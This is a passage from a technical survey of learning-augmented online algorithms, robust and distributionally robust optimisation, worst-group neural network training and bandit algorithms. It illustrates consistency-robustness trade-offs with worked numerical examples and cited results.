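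*On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Benomar and Perchet, 2025) sets out the standard measures. Let x be the unknown quantity, y the prediction, ALG(x, y) the algorithm's cost and OPT(x) the lowest cost with hindsight.

- Consistency is the largest value of ALG(x, x)/OPT(x) over all x, so it assumes that the prediction is right.
- Prediction robustness is the largest value of ALG(x, y)/OPT(x) over all x and y, so the prediction may be arbitrarily wrong.
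- Smoothness means that the ratio has a bound that rises gradually with the prediction error.

Consistency is a favourable-case guarantee, and prediction robustness is a worst-case guarantee. For both, lower numbers are better and 1 is perfect. An algorithm designer can set an upper limit on prediction robustness and then look for the best consistency, which is the same approach as Hodges and Lehmann's cap on the largest risk.

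### Renting or buying skis

The standard example is ski rental. Skis cost 1 a day to rent or b to buy, and nobody knows how many days, x, the season will last. A company deciding whether to rent cloud servers or buy its own faces the same problem. The optimal cost in hindsight is the smaller of x and b. Without a prediction, the best deterministic rule is to rent for b − 1 days and buy on day b, which always costs less than twice the optimum.

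Given a forecast that the season will last y days, the naive rule buys at once if y is at least b and otherwise rents for the whole season. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024; the corrected version of a 2018 conference paper) proves that the rule's cost exceeds the optimum by at most the prediction error. The rule is therefore perfectly consistent and smooth, but its ratio has no upper limit. If b = 100 and the forecast is 10 days but the season lasts 10,000, the rule pays 10,000 instead of 100.

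Their own rule follows the prediction less completely. The designer picks a number t between 0 and 1, where a smaller t means more trust. If y is at least b, the skier buys at the start of day tb, and otherwise at the start of day b/t (both rounded up). Ignoring the rounding, there are four cases to check:

- The forecaster predicts a long season and is right. The skier pays tb in rent and b for the skis, a total of (1 + t)b, when the optimum is b. The ratio is 1 + t.
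- The forecaster predicts a long season, but it ends on the day of purchase. The skier again pays (1 + t)b, but renting throughout would have cost only tb. The ratio is 1 + 1/t.
- The forecaster predicts a short season and is right. The skier rents throughout, which is optimal.
- The forecaster predicts a short season, but it lasts until the skier buys on day b/t. The skier pays b/t + b when the optimum is b. The ratio is 1 + 1/t.

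So consistency is 1 + t and prediction robustness is 1 + 1/t. For example, with a price of 100 and t = 0.5, a skier given a prediction of a long season buys on day 50, having paid 49 in rent, for a total of 149. The lowest possible total is 100 if the prediction is right and 50 if the season ends that day. The table gives the exact ratios for several values of t.

| t | Buys on day, if the prediction is long | Buys on day, if it is short | Consistency | Prediction robustness |
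|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 200 | 1.49 | 2.99 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 500 | 1.19 | 5.99 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.09 | 10.99 |

More trust soon becomes expensive. Going from t = 0.5 to t = 0.1 improves consistency by 0.4 and worsens prediction robustness by 8.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the forecaster is right, which the two ratios don't measure. Suppose the forecast is for a long season. Compared with buying on day 100, the rule with t = 0.5 saves 50 if the season lasts at least 100 days and loses at most 99 if it doesn't. Its average cost is therefore lower whenever the chance of a long season is above 99/149, or about 66%, even if every short season ends on the worst possible day.

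The rule is also smooth. Kumar and colleagues prove that its ratio is at most 1 + t + η/((1 − t) · OPT), where η is the prediction error and OPT is the optimal cost. If the forecaster predicts 110 days and the season lasts 90, the skier with t = 0.5 pays 149 instead of 90, a ratio of 1.66, which is within the bound of 1.94.

Choosing the day of purchase at random improves the trade-off. For expensive skis, the randomised version has a consistency of t/(1 − e^(−t)) and a prediction robustness of about 1/(1 − e^(−t)). With t = 0.5, these are 1.27 and 2.54, while a deterministic rule with the same consistency has a prediction robustness of about 4.7. But these ratios are for expected cost, so the skier can do worse on a single run. They are also calculated for a season whose length doesn't depend on the random choice.

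### Why no rule does better

Wei and Zhang (2020) prove in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* that these trade-offs are the best possible when buying skis costs much more than renting them for a day. In their model, the algorithm knows the price and receives a single prediction of the number of days.

The proof for the deterministic case is short, and two earlier papers had also found it. If the prediction is for a very long season, a skier who wants a consistency of 1 + t must buy by about day tb, because any later purchase costs too much if the prediction is right. But if the season ends on the day of purchase, the ratio is at least about 1 + 1/t, and the skier can't tell the two seasons apart until after buying. With a price of 100 and t = 0.5, the exact limit is 2.94, so the rule's figure of 2.99 is almost optimal.

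For randomised rules, Wei and Zhang treat the probability of buying on each day as a variable, so both guarantees become linear constraints. They solve the resulting linear programme and show that a rule with a prediction robustness of γ must have a consistency of at least γ ln(1 + 1/(γ − 1)). For γ = 2.54 this bound is 1.27, which matches the randomised rule above.

A bound for one type of prediction doesn't automatically apply to another. In online vertex cover, a graph arrives piece by piece, and the algorithm must select vertices so that every edge touches a selected one. The advice recommends which vertices to select rather than estimating a number. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Vertex Cover* (2026) explains that Wei and Zhang's result doesn't apply directly here, but proves the same deterministic trade-off. The proof uses a star, in which one central vertex has edges to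 many outer ones. Selecting the outer vertices one at a time is like renting, and selecting the centre is like buying.

How much robustness an algorithm loses by fully trusting its predictions depends on the problem. Wei and Zhang also study a machine that must process n jobs of unknown length, and may interrupt and resume them, to minimize the sum of their finishing times. Dividing the machine's time equally among the jobs gives a sum at most twice the optimum. An algorithm that fully trusts its predictions, with a consistency of 1, must have a prediction robustness of at least n, which is 100 for 100 jobs. If its consistency may be 1.01 instead, their lower bound drops from 100 to 3.8. An algorithm may not be able to reach 3.8, because they prove their general bound tight only at the two ends of the trade-off. For two jobs they find the whole frontier, and an algorithm can fully trust its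 predictions and still keep the sum within twice the optimum.

### Brittleness

Even when both ratios are the best attainable, they can guarantee little for a prediction that is almost right. Benomar and Perchet call an algorithm brittle if an arbitrarily small prediction error can raise its ratio to the prediction robustness bound. Their example is a search along a line for a target at an unknown distance to the east or west. The searcher walks back and forth, going farther each time. Without a prediction, the best deterministic method doubles the distance at every turn and walks at most nine times the distance to the target.

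The best deterministic method with a prediction places one of its turning points exactly at the predicted location. If the searcher triples the distance at every turn, the consistency is 2 and the prediction robustness is 10. If the prediction is 1,000 metres east, for example, the searcher turns at about 111 metres east, 333 west and 1,000 east of the start. If the target is at 1,000 metres, the total walk is about 2,000 metres. If it is at 1,001 metres, the searcher turns round one metre short of it, walks to 3,000 metres west of the start and comes back. The total is then about 10,000 metres, so an error of 0.1% has multiplied the distance by five. If the target is closer than predicted, the error does no harm, because the searcher passes the target on the way out.

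This resembles Hodges' estimator, which is extremely accurate at one value of θ and poor at nearby values. Consistency measures performance only when the prediction error is zero, so optimising it can make an algorithm depend on the prediction being exactly right.

Benomar and Perchet repair the search by moving the prediction outwards by a random amount before using it. A parameter ρ sets the average size of the move as a fraction of the predicted distance. The table gives their bounds on the expected ratio for a searcher who triples the distance at every turn. In the last two columns, the predicted distance is 0.1% or 1% less than the true distance.

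| ρ | Exact prediction | 0.1% short | 1% short |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2.0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.26 | 3.70 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.53 | 2.82 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.02 | 3.16 |

The ratio never exceeds 10 on any run. Worsening the consistency by 5%, from 2 to 2.1, is thus enough to make errors of 0.1% nearly harmless, but a searcher who expects errors of 1% should choose a larger ρ.

In some problems, such as one-way trading, every Pareto-optimal algorithm is brittle. A one-way trader converts a sum of money into another currency bit by bit, without knowing future exchange rates. *Pareto-Optimality, Smoothness, and Stochasticity in Learning-Augmented One-Max-Search* (2025) credits the proof to Elenter and colleagues, who suggested in 2024 that the user should specify how fast performance may deteriorate as the error grows, which means giving up some consistency or prediction robustness. In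 one-max search, where the trader must convert the whole sum at a single rate, an earlier Pareto-optimal algorithm was brittle, but the 2025 paper gives a deterministic algorithm that is both Pareto-optimal and smooth.

Avoiding brittleness may still leave several Pareto-optimal algorithms to choose from. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) notes that one may be better for some errors and worse for others. In ski rental, the average case matters even after consistency and prediction robustness are fixed. Benomar and Perchet find a family of rules for which both are identical, but the smoothest rule has a worse average cost when the prediction leads to the right decision with some probability between one half and 1.

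### A different rule for each prediction

Consistency and prediction robustness are both worst cases over all possible predictions, although the algorithm sees the actual prediction before it acts. *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Li, Christianson and Li, 2025) calculates both ratios separately for each prediction. It calls an algorithm strongly optimal if it is Pareto-optimal for every prediction.

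The 2018 ski-rental rule fails this test. With b = 100 and t = 0.5, a prediction of 60 days makes the skier wait until day 200 to buy. Planning to buy on day 100 instead would lower the worst-case ratio from 2.99 to 1.99 if the prediction is wrong, and would lose nothing if it is right, since the skier rents for 60 days under either plan. Waiting until day 200 is wasteful in the same way as policy B at the start of the report. The waste doesn't show in the rule's overall worst-case ratio because long predictions already bring that ratio close to 3.

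However, the improvement can make the rule brittle. Suppose the prediction is 99 days and the season lasts 110. Under the 2018 rule, the skier rents throughout and pays 110. Strong optimality requires the skier to buy on day 100, the only way to reach 1.99, and so pay 199. To remedy this in one-max search, Li and colleagues require good performance for every true value within a chosen distance of the prediction, and they prove that an algorithm can be strongly optimal in this more tolerant sense too. Their algorithms also did better than earlier ones for most predictions in tests on computer power management and on trading a stock-market volatility index.

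### Bidding for an unknown amount

In randomised bidding, a small sacrifice in the worst case can achieve a lot. A player makes increasing bids until one reaches a hidden threshold, and pays the sum of all the bids. A computer that restarts a job with ever longer time limits has the same problem. If the player doubles the bid each time, the total cost is at most 4 times the threshold. The best randomised method has an expected cost of at most e (about 2.72) times the threshold.

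In *The Pareto Frontier of Randomized Learning-Augmented Online Bidding*, Degryse, Zaakour and colleagues (2026) add a prediction of the threshold and work out the best consistency for almost every level of robustness. The figures below follow from their formulas.

| Prediction robustness | Consistency of their method |
|---:|---:|
| 2.72 | 2.72 |
| 2.89 | 1.44 |
| 3.00 | 1.38 |
| 4.00 | 1.20 |

Raising the worst case by 6%, from the minimum of 2.72 to 2.89, nearly halves the cost when the prediction is right. Raising it from 2.89 to 4 is a much larger increase and reduces that cost much less. For worst cases of 2.89 or more, provably no method has a better consistency. Between 2.72 and 2.89, the upper and lower bounds don't quite meet.

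### Buying electricity with a peak charge

Large electricity users often pay both for the energy they use and for their highest demand during the billing period. In *Peak-Aware One-Way Trading*, Bibbens, Lechowicz and colleagues (2026) study a buyer who must purchase one unit over T rounds at changing prices, and who also pays C times the largest single purchase. A low price is a reason to buy a lot at once, but a large purchase creates a peak that later decisions cannot remove.

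An obvious way to use advice, following it for half of each purchase and a safe policy for the other half, can cost far more than the best plan. Suppose T is 100, every price is zero, and the advice is to buy everything in one round. The best plan buys 1/100 in each round and pays C/100. The mixture buys at least half a unit in one round and pays at least C/2, 50 times as much. Bibbens and colleagues prove that the ratio of such a mixture's cost to the best plan's cost can grow in proportion to T. Side-by-side running avoids this problem because it discards the loser's work, whereas here the buyer keeps half of every bad purchase.

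The algorithm tracks what following the advice would have cost, including the peak charge, and follows it only while that cost stays within a budget. In each round it buys the larger of the advised amount and the safe policy's amount, up to a limit. This achieves the best possible trade-off between consistency and robustness, up to constant factors. If prices lie between L and U, the best ratio without advice is of order √(U/(L + C/T)). A consistency close to 1 requires a robustness of order U/(L + C/T), the square of that ratio. The buyer must also know T in advance, because otherwise every algorithm's ratio grows at least in proportion to T.

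The researchers tested the method on past electricity prices from four U.S. regions, using the previous day's market prices as the prediction. The algorithms that used predictions came within about 20% of the hindsight optimum on average. These prices were fairly predictable, so the test is better evidence of the benefit of good advice than of protection from bad advice.

### Choosing an offer with a doubtful forecast

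In optimal stopping, offers arrive one at a time, and the decision-maker must accept or reject each of them for good. Guarantees are stated as a share of the expected best offer, so higher is now better. If the offers are independent draws from a known distribution, accepting the first offer above a well-chosen, falling threshold guarantees a share of 0.745. This is called the prophet problem, after a prophet who can foresee every offer. If the distribution is unknown, the problem is essentially the secretary problem. The best rule rejects everything during the first 37% of the time, then accepts the first offer better than all before it, which guarantees a share of 1/e, or about 0.368.

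Kehne and Kesselheim (2025), in *Prophet and Secretary at the Same Time*, ask what a rule can guarantee when it receives a distribution that may be wrong. Choosing between the two known rules by lottery gives one set of trade-offs. Their own rule does much better by dividing the time into three phases:

1. It rejects every offer.
2. It accepts an offer that is the best so far and also exceeds a threshold based on the supposed distribution.
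3. It accepts any offer that is the best so far.

The rule takes an offer only if it is the best so far, so a wrong distribution can only make the rule choose at a bad time. The lengths of the first and last phases limit that damage. The table, calculated from the paper's formulas, compares the shares that the rule and the lottery guarantee.

| Share if the distribution is wrong | Three-phase rule, distribution right | Lottery, distribution right |
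|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.368 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Lowering the worst-case share from 0.368 to 0.35, a loss of less than 5%, raises the share under a correct distribution by more than a third.

Kehne and Kesselheim also prove that no stopping rule can achieve both 0.745 and 1/e, even if it adapts to the offers it sees. They start from a distribution for which 0.745 is the most that any rule can guarantee. To reach that figure, a rule must be ready to accept a large offer very early. They then alter the distribution so that large offers become much more common and enormous ones occasionally appear. The first large offer looks the same under both distributions, so a rule that accepts it early under the original also does so under the altered one, and misses the enormous offers. Waiting to find out which distribution is right would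 prevent this, but would lose some of the 0.745 if the original was correct.

The loss the theorem establishes is tiny. For a rule that keeps the full 1/e, the paper's formula shows only that its other share must fall short of 0.745 by at least a few billionths. The three-phase rule falls short by 0.377, so the smallest possible shortfall lies somewhere in between. Kehne and Kesselheim show that a rule can't in general rely on a forecast distribution just because it is close to the true one, since a very rare offer can account for most of the expected maximum while hardly changing the distribution.

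## Robust optimisation since 2004: paying for protection against a set of possibilities

Many plans depend on hundreds of uncertain numbers, such as costs, weights or travel times. Robust optimisation defines a set of values these numbers could take, called the uncertainty set, and looks for the plan whose worst case over that set is best. In an early version from 1973, Allen Soyster let every number take its worst value at once. That gives complete protection, but it reserves resources for a coincidence that may be extremely unlikely.

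### A budget for errors

In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim let the planner limit how many numbers are assumed to deviate at once. Suppose a constraint contains n uncertain numbers, each with a nominal value and a largest possible deviation. The planner chooses a budget Γ between 0 and n, and the plan must satisfy the constraint whenever at most Γ of the numbers deviate from their nominal values. If Γ is 2.8, two may deviate fully and a third by up to 80% of its largest deviation. A budget of 0 ignores the uncertainty, and a budget of n gives Soyster's method.

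The planner can account for the many possible choices of which numbers go wrong without listing them. Finding the most harmful choice for a given plan is a linear programme, so it has a dual, a minimisation problem with the same optimal value. Putting the dual into the original problem gives a single programme that is still linear and only moderately larger.

Bertsimas and Sim tested this on a knapsack problem with 200 items. Each item was worth between 16 and 77 and had a nominal weight between 20 and 29. Its true weight could differ from the nominal weight by up to 10%, and the knapsack could hold a total weight of 4,000. With no protection, the best selection was worth 5,592.

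| Budget Γ | Bound on the chance of overloading | Value | Loss of value |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.8 | 45% | 5,585 | 0.13% |
| 36.8 | 0.57% | 5,506 | 1.54% |
| 82 | 0.0000005% | 5,408 | 3.29% |
| 200 | 0 | 5,283 | 5.50% |

The budget in the second row covers full deviations in fewer than a fifth of the items and reserves less than 3% of the capacity. This is enough because some items turn out lighter than expected and offset the heavy ones. If the errors are independent and symmetric, the chance of overloading is at most about 1 − Φ((Γ − 1)/√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the budget needed for a given level of safety grows only as √n. With 20,000 items, a budget of about 359, under 2% of them, would give the same 0.57%.

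The probability bound assumes that the errors are independent. If the scales read low and every item is 10% heavier than its label, the selection in the second row weighs about 4,290 and overloads the knapsack. Only full protection covers that case, and it reduces the value by 5.5% in this example. A planner who suspects a common cause of error should include it in the uncertainty set instead of relying on a budget for separate errors.

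### The price when some decisions can wait

Some parts of a plan can be adjusted once the uncertain values are known. In *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs*, Schwientek, Teichert and colleagues (2025) consider a chemical plant whose engineers must fix the size of the equipment in advance but can adjust temperatures and flows during operation. They define the price of robustness as the performance lost in the nominal scenario. To measure it, they keep the robust equipment, choose the best operating settings for the nominal scenario, and compare the plant's performance with that of one designed for that scenario alone.

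Without the second step, the comparison would penalise the robust plant for settings that its operators would use only in bad conditions. The performance given up for robustness is also a list of numbers, since a plant may have separate targets for cost, quality and emissions. Engineers who weigh these targets differently will choose different settings, so they may give up different amounts of performance with the same equipment.

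The method handles a finite list of scenarios. It starts with a few, finds the best design for them, tests that design on the whole list, adds the scenarios that turn out worse than expected, and repeats. This usually saves a lot of computation. Because the list is finite, a worse scenario may lie between the listed ones, so Schwientek and colleagues recommend refining the list around the worst cases found.

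### Repairing a wasteful worst-case optimum

Suppose a firm splits its money between a project that returns exactly 1 per unit invested and another that returns between 1 and 3. Every split has a worst-case return of 1 per unit, so a solver that maximises the worst case may output any of them, although putting everything in the second project is never worse and usually better. Dan Iancu and Nikolaos Trichakis studied this problem for linear robust optimisation in *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization* (2014). They call a worst-case optimum Pareto robustly optimal if no other plan does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one.

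Their fix is a second optimisation. It starts with the worst-case optimal plan and one scenario from the interior of the uncertainty set, and finds the change to the plan that most improves the result in that scenario without worsening it in any other. The changed plan is efficient, and if no change helps, the original plan already was.

One scenario is enough because the difference in payoff between two plans is linear in the uncertain numbers. If this difference is zero at an interior point and positive somewhere else, it must be negative on the opposite side of the point. A plan that is never worse and sometimes better must therefore be better at every interior point. In the example, the improvement shows up when the second project returns 2 but not when it returns 1, which is at the edge of the set.

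The second problem is about as hard as the first, so the repair takes little extra computation. Iancu and Trichakis found significant potential gains in portfolio, inventory and project-management examples. *Pareto Efficiency in Nonlinear Robust Optimization* extends the theory to payoffs that are nonlinear in the plan but linear in the uncertain numbers.

The repair can miss waste when some decisions are made after new information arrives. *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens* (Bertsimas, ten Eikelder and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from radiotherapy. Two parts of a tumour each need a total dose between 50 and 60, and measurements midway through treatment reveal the exact requirements. In each of two stages, the doctor gives both parts the same dose, which must be between 20 and 40. The aim is to keep the total dose low, because healthy tissue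 receives a fixed fraction of it.

| Required doses | First dose 25, second adjusted | First dose 35, second adjusted | First dose 35, second fixed at 25 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 60 and 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 50 and 55 | 55 | 55 | 60 |
| 50 and 50 | 50 | 55 | 60 |

All three plans have the same worst case. If the second dose can't depend on the measurements, every plan with a total of 60 is efficient, so a first dose of 35 looks as good as one of 25. But because the second dose must be at least 20, a first dose of 35 commits the doctor to a total of at least 55, while any first dose from 20 to 30 lets the doctor stop at 50.

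Bertsimas and colleagues prove that a broad class of two-stage linear problems always has an efficient first-stage decision and an efficient second-stage rule that is piecewise linear. In their facility-location experiment, plans that were efficient in this sense, or nearly so, kept the same worst-case guarantee and could do substantially better outside the worst case than both ordinary worst-case optima and plans repaired by the older method.

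### Robust Markov decision processes

The problem of memory returns with longer sequences of decisions. In a Markov decision process, the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state, and each step earns a reward. The robust version allows these transition probabilities to lie anywhere in an uncertainty set. Grand-Clément explains that efficient algorithms exist for rectangular sets, which let an imaginary opponent choose the probabilities for each state separately. A stricter form of rectangularity also lets the opponent choose separately for each action.

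One of his examples shows how much this choice matters. From the starting state, the first action leads to a good state with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. Otherwise the system goes to a bad state, and from either state it returns to the start. Each visit to the good state earns 1. If the opponent can choose the two probabilities separately, it can make both actions lead to the bad state every time, so no policy can guarantee more than 0. If the two probabilities must sum to 1, choosing an action by tossing a coin earns 1 on half the rounds, whatever p is.

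No policy has a better worst case, because every policy earns exactly that when p is one half. But if p stays the same throughout and isn't one half, a policy can do better than tossing a coin every round. After a first toss, it could repeat any action that led to the good state and switch after a bad one. It would then choose the first action with probability p in each later round, so its chance of success would be p² + (1 − p)², which is one half when p is one half and 82% when p is 0.9. The algorithms for rectangular sets return policies without memory, which are sufficient for the best worst case but can miss this kind of improvement.

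Iancu and Trichakis's test with a single interior scenario would also miss it, because at p = 0.5 the two policies have the same expected reward, although the policy with memory is better at every other value of p. The earlier argument doesn't apply because the reward isn't linear in p.

Rectangular sets can also be too conservative, like Soyster's model, because they allow the worst to happen in every state. Grand-Clément describes one alternative, the "lightning does not strike twice" set, which limits how many deviations the opponent may use, much like Bertsimas and Sim's budget.

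### Protecting an average

Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the largest expected loss over a set of distributions, so it protects against errors in the assumed probabilities rather than in the problem's parameters. It reduces to the average-case problem when the set contains only the nominal distribution, and to the worst-case problem when the set contains every distribution over the possible outcomes.

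A common example is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. It is also the worst expected cost when no outcome may become more than 1/α times as likely as the nominal model says. Applied to three of the four policies at the start of the report, with their original probabilities, it gives these values:

| Fraction of outcomes | A | C | D |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
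| 100% (the average) | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 5.6 | 3.8 | 5 |
| 20% | 11 | 5 | 5 |
| 10% or less (the worst case) | 20 | 7 | 5 |

C is the better choice for fractions above 20%, and D is better below that. But CVaR still depends on the nominal probabilities. If the hostile environment's probability is 20% instead of 10%, the CVaR of A at the 20% level rises from 11 to 20. Gotoh and colleagues therefore also study a robust version of CVaR, whose sensitivity to small errors in the model depends on how widely the costs in the tail are spread.

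### Why a small set costs little on average

Gotoh, Kim and Lim showed in 2017 that a little robustness reduces variability at first order and average performance only at second order. This follows from a short calculation. Let M(x) and S(x) be the mean and standard deviation of the cost under the nominal distribution. Suppose an opponent can multiply the probability of each outcome by 1 + z, where z has mean zero and a standard deviation of at most r.

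1. The expected cost rises by the covariance of z and the cost.
2. That covariance is at most r × S(x). The opponent reaches this limit by making z proportional to the cost minus its mean, provided r is small enough that no probability becomes negative. The worst expected cost is then M(x) + rS(x).
3. At x₀, the best decision for the nominal model, the slope M′ is zero. The robust decision satisfies M′(x) + rS′(x) = 0, so for small r it differs from x₀ by about −rS′/M″, with both derivatives taken at x₀.
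4. This move lowers the standard deviation by about r(S′)²/M″ and raises the mean cost by about r²(S′)²/(2M″).

The mean therefore rises by only r/2 for each unit of reduction in the standard deviation. The 2017 paper penalises distance from the nominal distribution instead of setting a fixed limit on it, so the variance replaces the standard deviation, but the argument is the same. Like the earlier flatness argument, it requires smooth functions and an optimum that isn't on the boundary of a constraint.

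We can calculate exact figures for the earlier example, in which the cost is x² in an ordinary environment (probability 0.9) and (10 − x)² in a hostile one (probability 0.1). In this example, the opponent makes the hostile environment more likely.

| r | Hostile probability guarded against | Robust x | Mean cost | Standard deviation |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10% | 1 | 9 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 13% | 1.3 | 9.09 | 22.2 |
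| 0.5 | 25% | 2.5 | 11.25 | 15 |
| 1 | 40% | 4 | 18 | 6 |
| 1.33 | 50% | 5 | 25 | 0 |

The first step raises the mean cost by 1% and reduces the standard deviation by 7.5%. The last row shows the minimax design, which has the same cost in both environments.

In *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Gotoh and colleagues treat such a table as a frontier between performance and robustness. They prove for many kinds of uncertainty set that, while the set is small, the solutions found as it grows stay close to the best possible combinations of mean cost and sensitivity to model error. S is the standard deviation of the cost for some kinds of set, its full range for others, and different measures of spread for the rest. A planner who chooses the wrong kind of set can end up with a decision that is more sensitive than the nominal one to the errors that matter.

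Gotoh and colleagues recommend using the frontier to choose the size of the set. A common alternative is to make the set large enough to contain the true distribution with, say, 95% confidence, but this does not necessarily give good results on new data. Another is to choose the size with the lowest estimated cost on new data. Robust decisions sometimes beat the nominal decision by that measure, but Gotoh and colleagues warn that this is not guaranteed and that any gain is likely to be small. The main reason to choose a robust decision is its lower sensitivity, and a planner may reasonably accept a somewhat higher mean cost in return.

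By the calculation above, lowering the standard deviation by a small amount Δ raises the mean above its minimum by about Δ²M″/(2(S′)²). This increase is large when the mean rises steeply on either side of its minimum (large M″), or when changing the decision hardly affects the standard deviation (small S′).

In such cases, changing the system may help more than changing the decision. Gotoh and colleagues give the example of a shop that can return unsold stock. Suppose it buys 100 items at 6 each and prices them at 10. It makes 400 if it sells them all and loses 200 if it sells only 40. If the supplier takes unsold items back at 5 each, the loss of 200 becomes a profit of 100, and the gap between the two results falls from 600 to 300, before any charge for the contract. Ordering less would also narrow the gap, but the shop would lose sales when demand was high.

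### Training for the worst group

*Mixed Strategies for Robust Optimization of Unknown Objectives* (Sessa, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2020) uses an opponent who changes the probabilities as part of a training method. An algorithm plays a repeated game against a simulated opponent, which shifts weight towards conditions in which earlier choices did badly. The algorithm responds with the choice that looks best under the current weights, and finally returns a random mixture of all its choices. If one choice earns 1 in the first condition and 0 in the second, and another does the reverse, neither guarantees more than 0, but an equal mixture has an expected reward of one half in both conditions. A single run can still earn 0, and the benefit disappears if a real opponent sees which choice was drawn before setting the condition.

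Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) applied a similar game to neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They divided the training examples into known groups and minimised the average loss in the worst group. At each step, their algorithm increases the weight of groups with high loss and then adjusts the network to reduce the weighted loss. The opponent in this game can change only how common each group is, unlike an attacker who alters individual inputs.

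They used three datasets in which an irrelevant feature usually predicts the answer. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of the training images show the bird against its usual background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" usually accompany contradictions. The table gives average accuracy followed by accuracy in the worst group, in per cent.

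| Data | Ordinary training | Worst-group training, usual regularisation | Worst-group training, early stopping |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 / 60.0 | 97.4 / 76.9 | 93.2 / 86.0 |
| CelebA | 94.8 / 41.1 | 94.7 / 41.1 | 91.8 / 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 82.5 / 65.7 | 82.0 / 66.4 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

On CelebA, the new objective alone brought no improvement. A large network can fit almost every training example, including the rare ones, so the training loss is near zero in every group and the objective has nothing left to improve. The errors appear only on new examples. Regularisation, here early stopping or a penalty on large weights, prevents the perfect fit, so better accuracy on some groups comes at the expense of others. Ordinary training then favours the common groups. With a strong penalty on weights, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped to 21.3% under ordinary training, compared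 with 84.6% under worst-group training.

With early stopping, worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose by 47 percentage points, while average accuracy fell by 3. This trade-off is an experimental result, not a proven limit, and later experiments suggest that much simpler methods can often do about as well. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022), in *Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy*, discarded examples from the larger groups until all were the same size, or sampled the small groups more often. Both methods roughly matched worst-group training on Waterbirds and CelebA. On MultiNLI they reached only about 69%, compared with 78% for worst-group training, so balancing isn't always a substitute. Part of the benefit came from choosing the training settings by worst-group accuracy, which raised even ordinary training to about 85% on Waterbirds.

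In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network in the ordinary way, then retrained only its last layer on a small balanced set of held-out examples. Worst-group accuracy was 92.9% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA and 74.7% on MultiNLI, and average accuracy was 94.2%, 91.3% and 82.1% respectively. On Waterbirds, the ordinary network had evidently learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. Most of the apparent conflict between average and worst-group accuracy on that dataset therefore came from how the network combined its features.

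The comparison with Sagawa and colleagues is slightly uneven, because the last-layer method trains on held-out examples that the earlier method used only to choose settings. Small differences in accuracy also mean little, because the CelebA test set contains only 180 blond men, so a measured accuracy of 88% has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. All these methods need group labels, at least in the held-out data, and high accuracy in the worst labelled group doesn't rule out much lower accuracy in an unlabelled one.

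## Online learning since 2012: one method for random and for hostile data

Robust optimisation starts from a set of possibilities that the planner writes down in advance. An online learner makes the same kind of decision many times and learns from each result. The data may be random, which makes them fairly easy to learn from, or an opponent may have arranged them to mislead it. The learner usually can't tell beforehand which it will face.

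The simplest version is the bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. In each of T rounds the learner picks one of K options and receives a payoff between 0 and 1, but never sees what payoff the other options would have given. A website that shows each visitor one of several headlines has this problem. Regret here is the total payoff of the best single option minus the learner's own total.

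Suppose there are K options and T rounds, and each option's payoffs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The best methods have a regret of order (log T)/Δ, summed over the inferior options, where Δ is the gap between an inferior option's average payoff and that of the best option. If an opponent sets the payoffs, the best attainable regret is of order √(KT). With two options, a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, (log T)/Δ is about 138 and √(KT) is about 1,414. Random data are favourable only when the gap is large enough to detect. If the gap is 0.001, (log T)/Δ is about 13,800, which is useless as a bound because always picking the worse option gives a regret of only 1,000.

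### Why each method fails on the other's data

UCB1, a standard method for random data, picks the option with the highest plausible average, which is the option's average reward so far plus an allowance for uncertainty that shrinks as the option is tried more. UCB1 is deterministic, so an opponent who knows the method can predict each choice. With two options, the opponent can give the predicted choice a reward of 0 and the other a reward of 1. Over T rounds, UCB1 then collects no reward, while one of the options has a total reward of at least T/2. An opponent can do this to any deterministic method.

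Exp3, a standard method for hostile data, chooses at random and gives higher probabilities to options that have done well. Over T rounds, its original version also spends a share of the rounds of order 1/√T trying all the options equally. This exploration adds a loss of order √T, even when the data are random and the best option has long been obvious.

### Watching for an opponent

Bubeck and Slivkins (2012), in *The best of both worlds*, asked whether one algorithm could nearly match both rates without knowing which kind of data it faced. Their algorithm, SAO, starts by assuming that the data are random. For two options, a simplified version works in three phases:

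1. It picks between the options at random until one looks clearly better.
2. It mostly plays that option. If the first phase took τ rounds, it still tries the other one with probability τ/(2t) in round t. After each round, it checks whether the apparent gap is still close to the one it first found, and whether two different estimates of each option's average agree.
3. If a check fails, it switches permanently to a version of Exp3.

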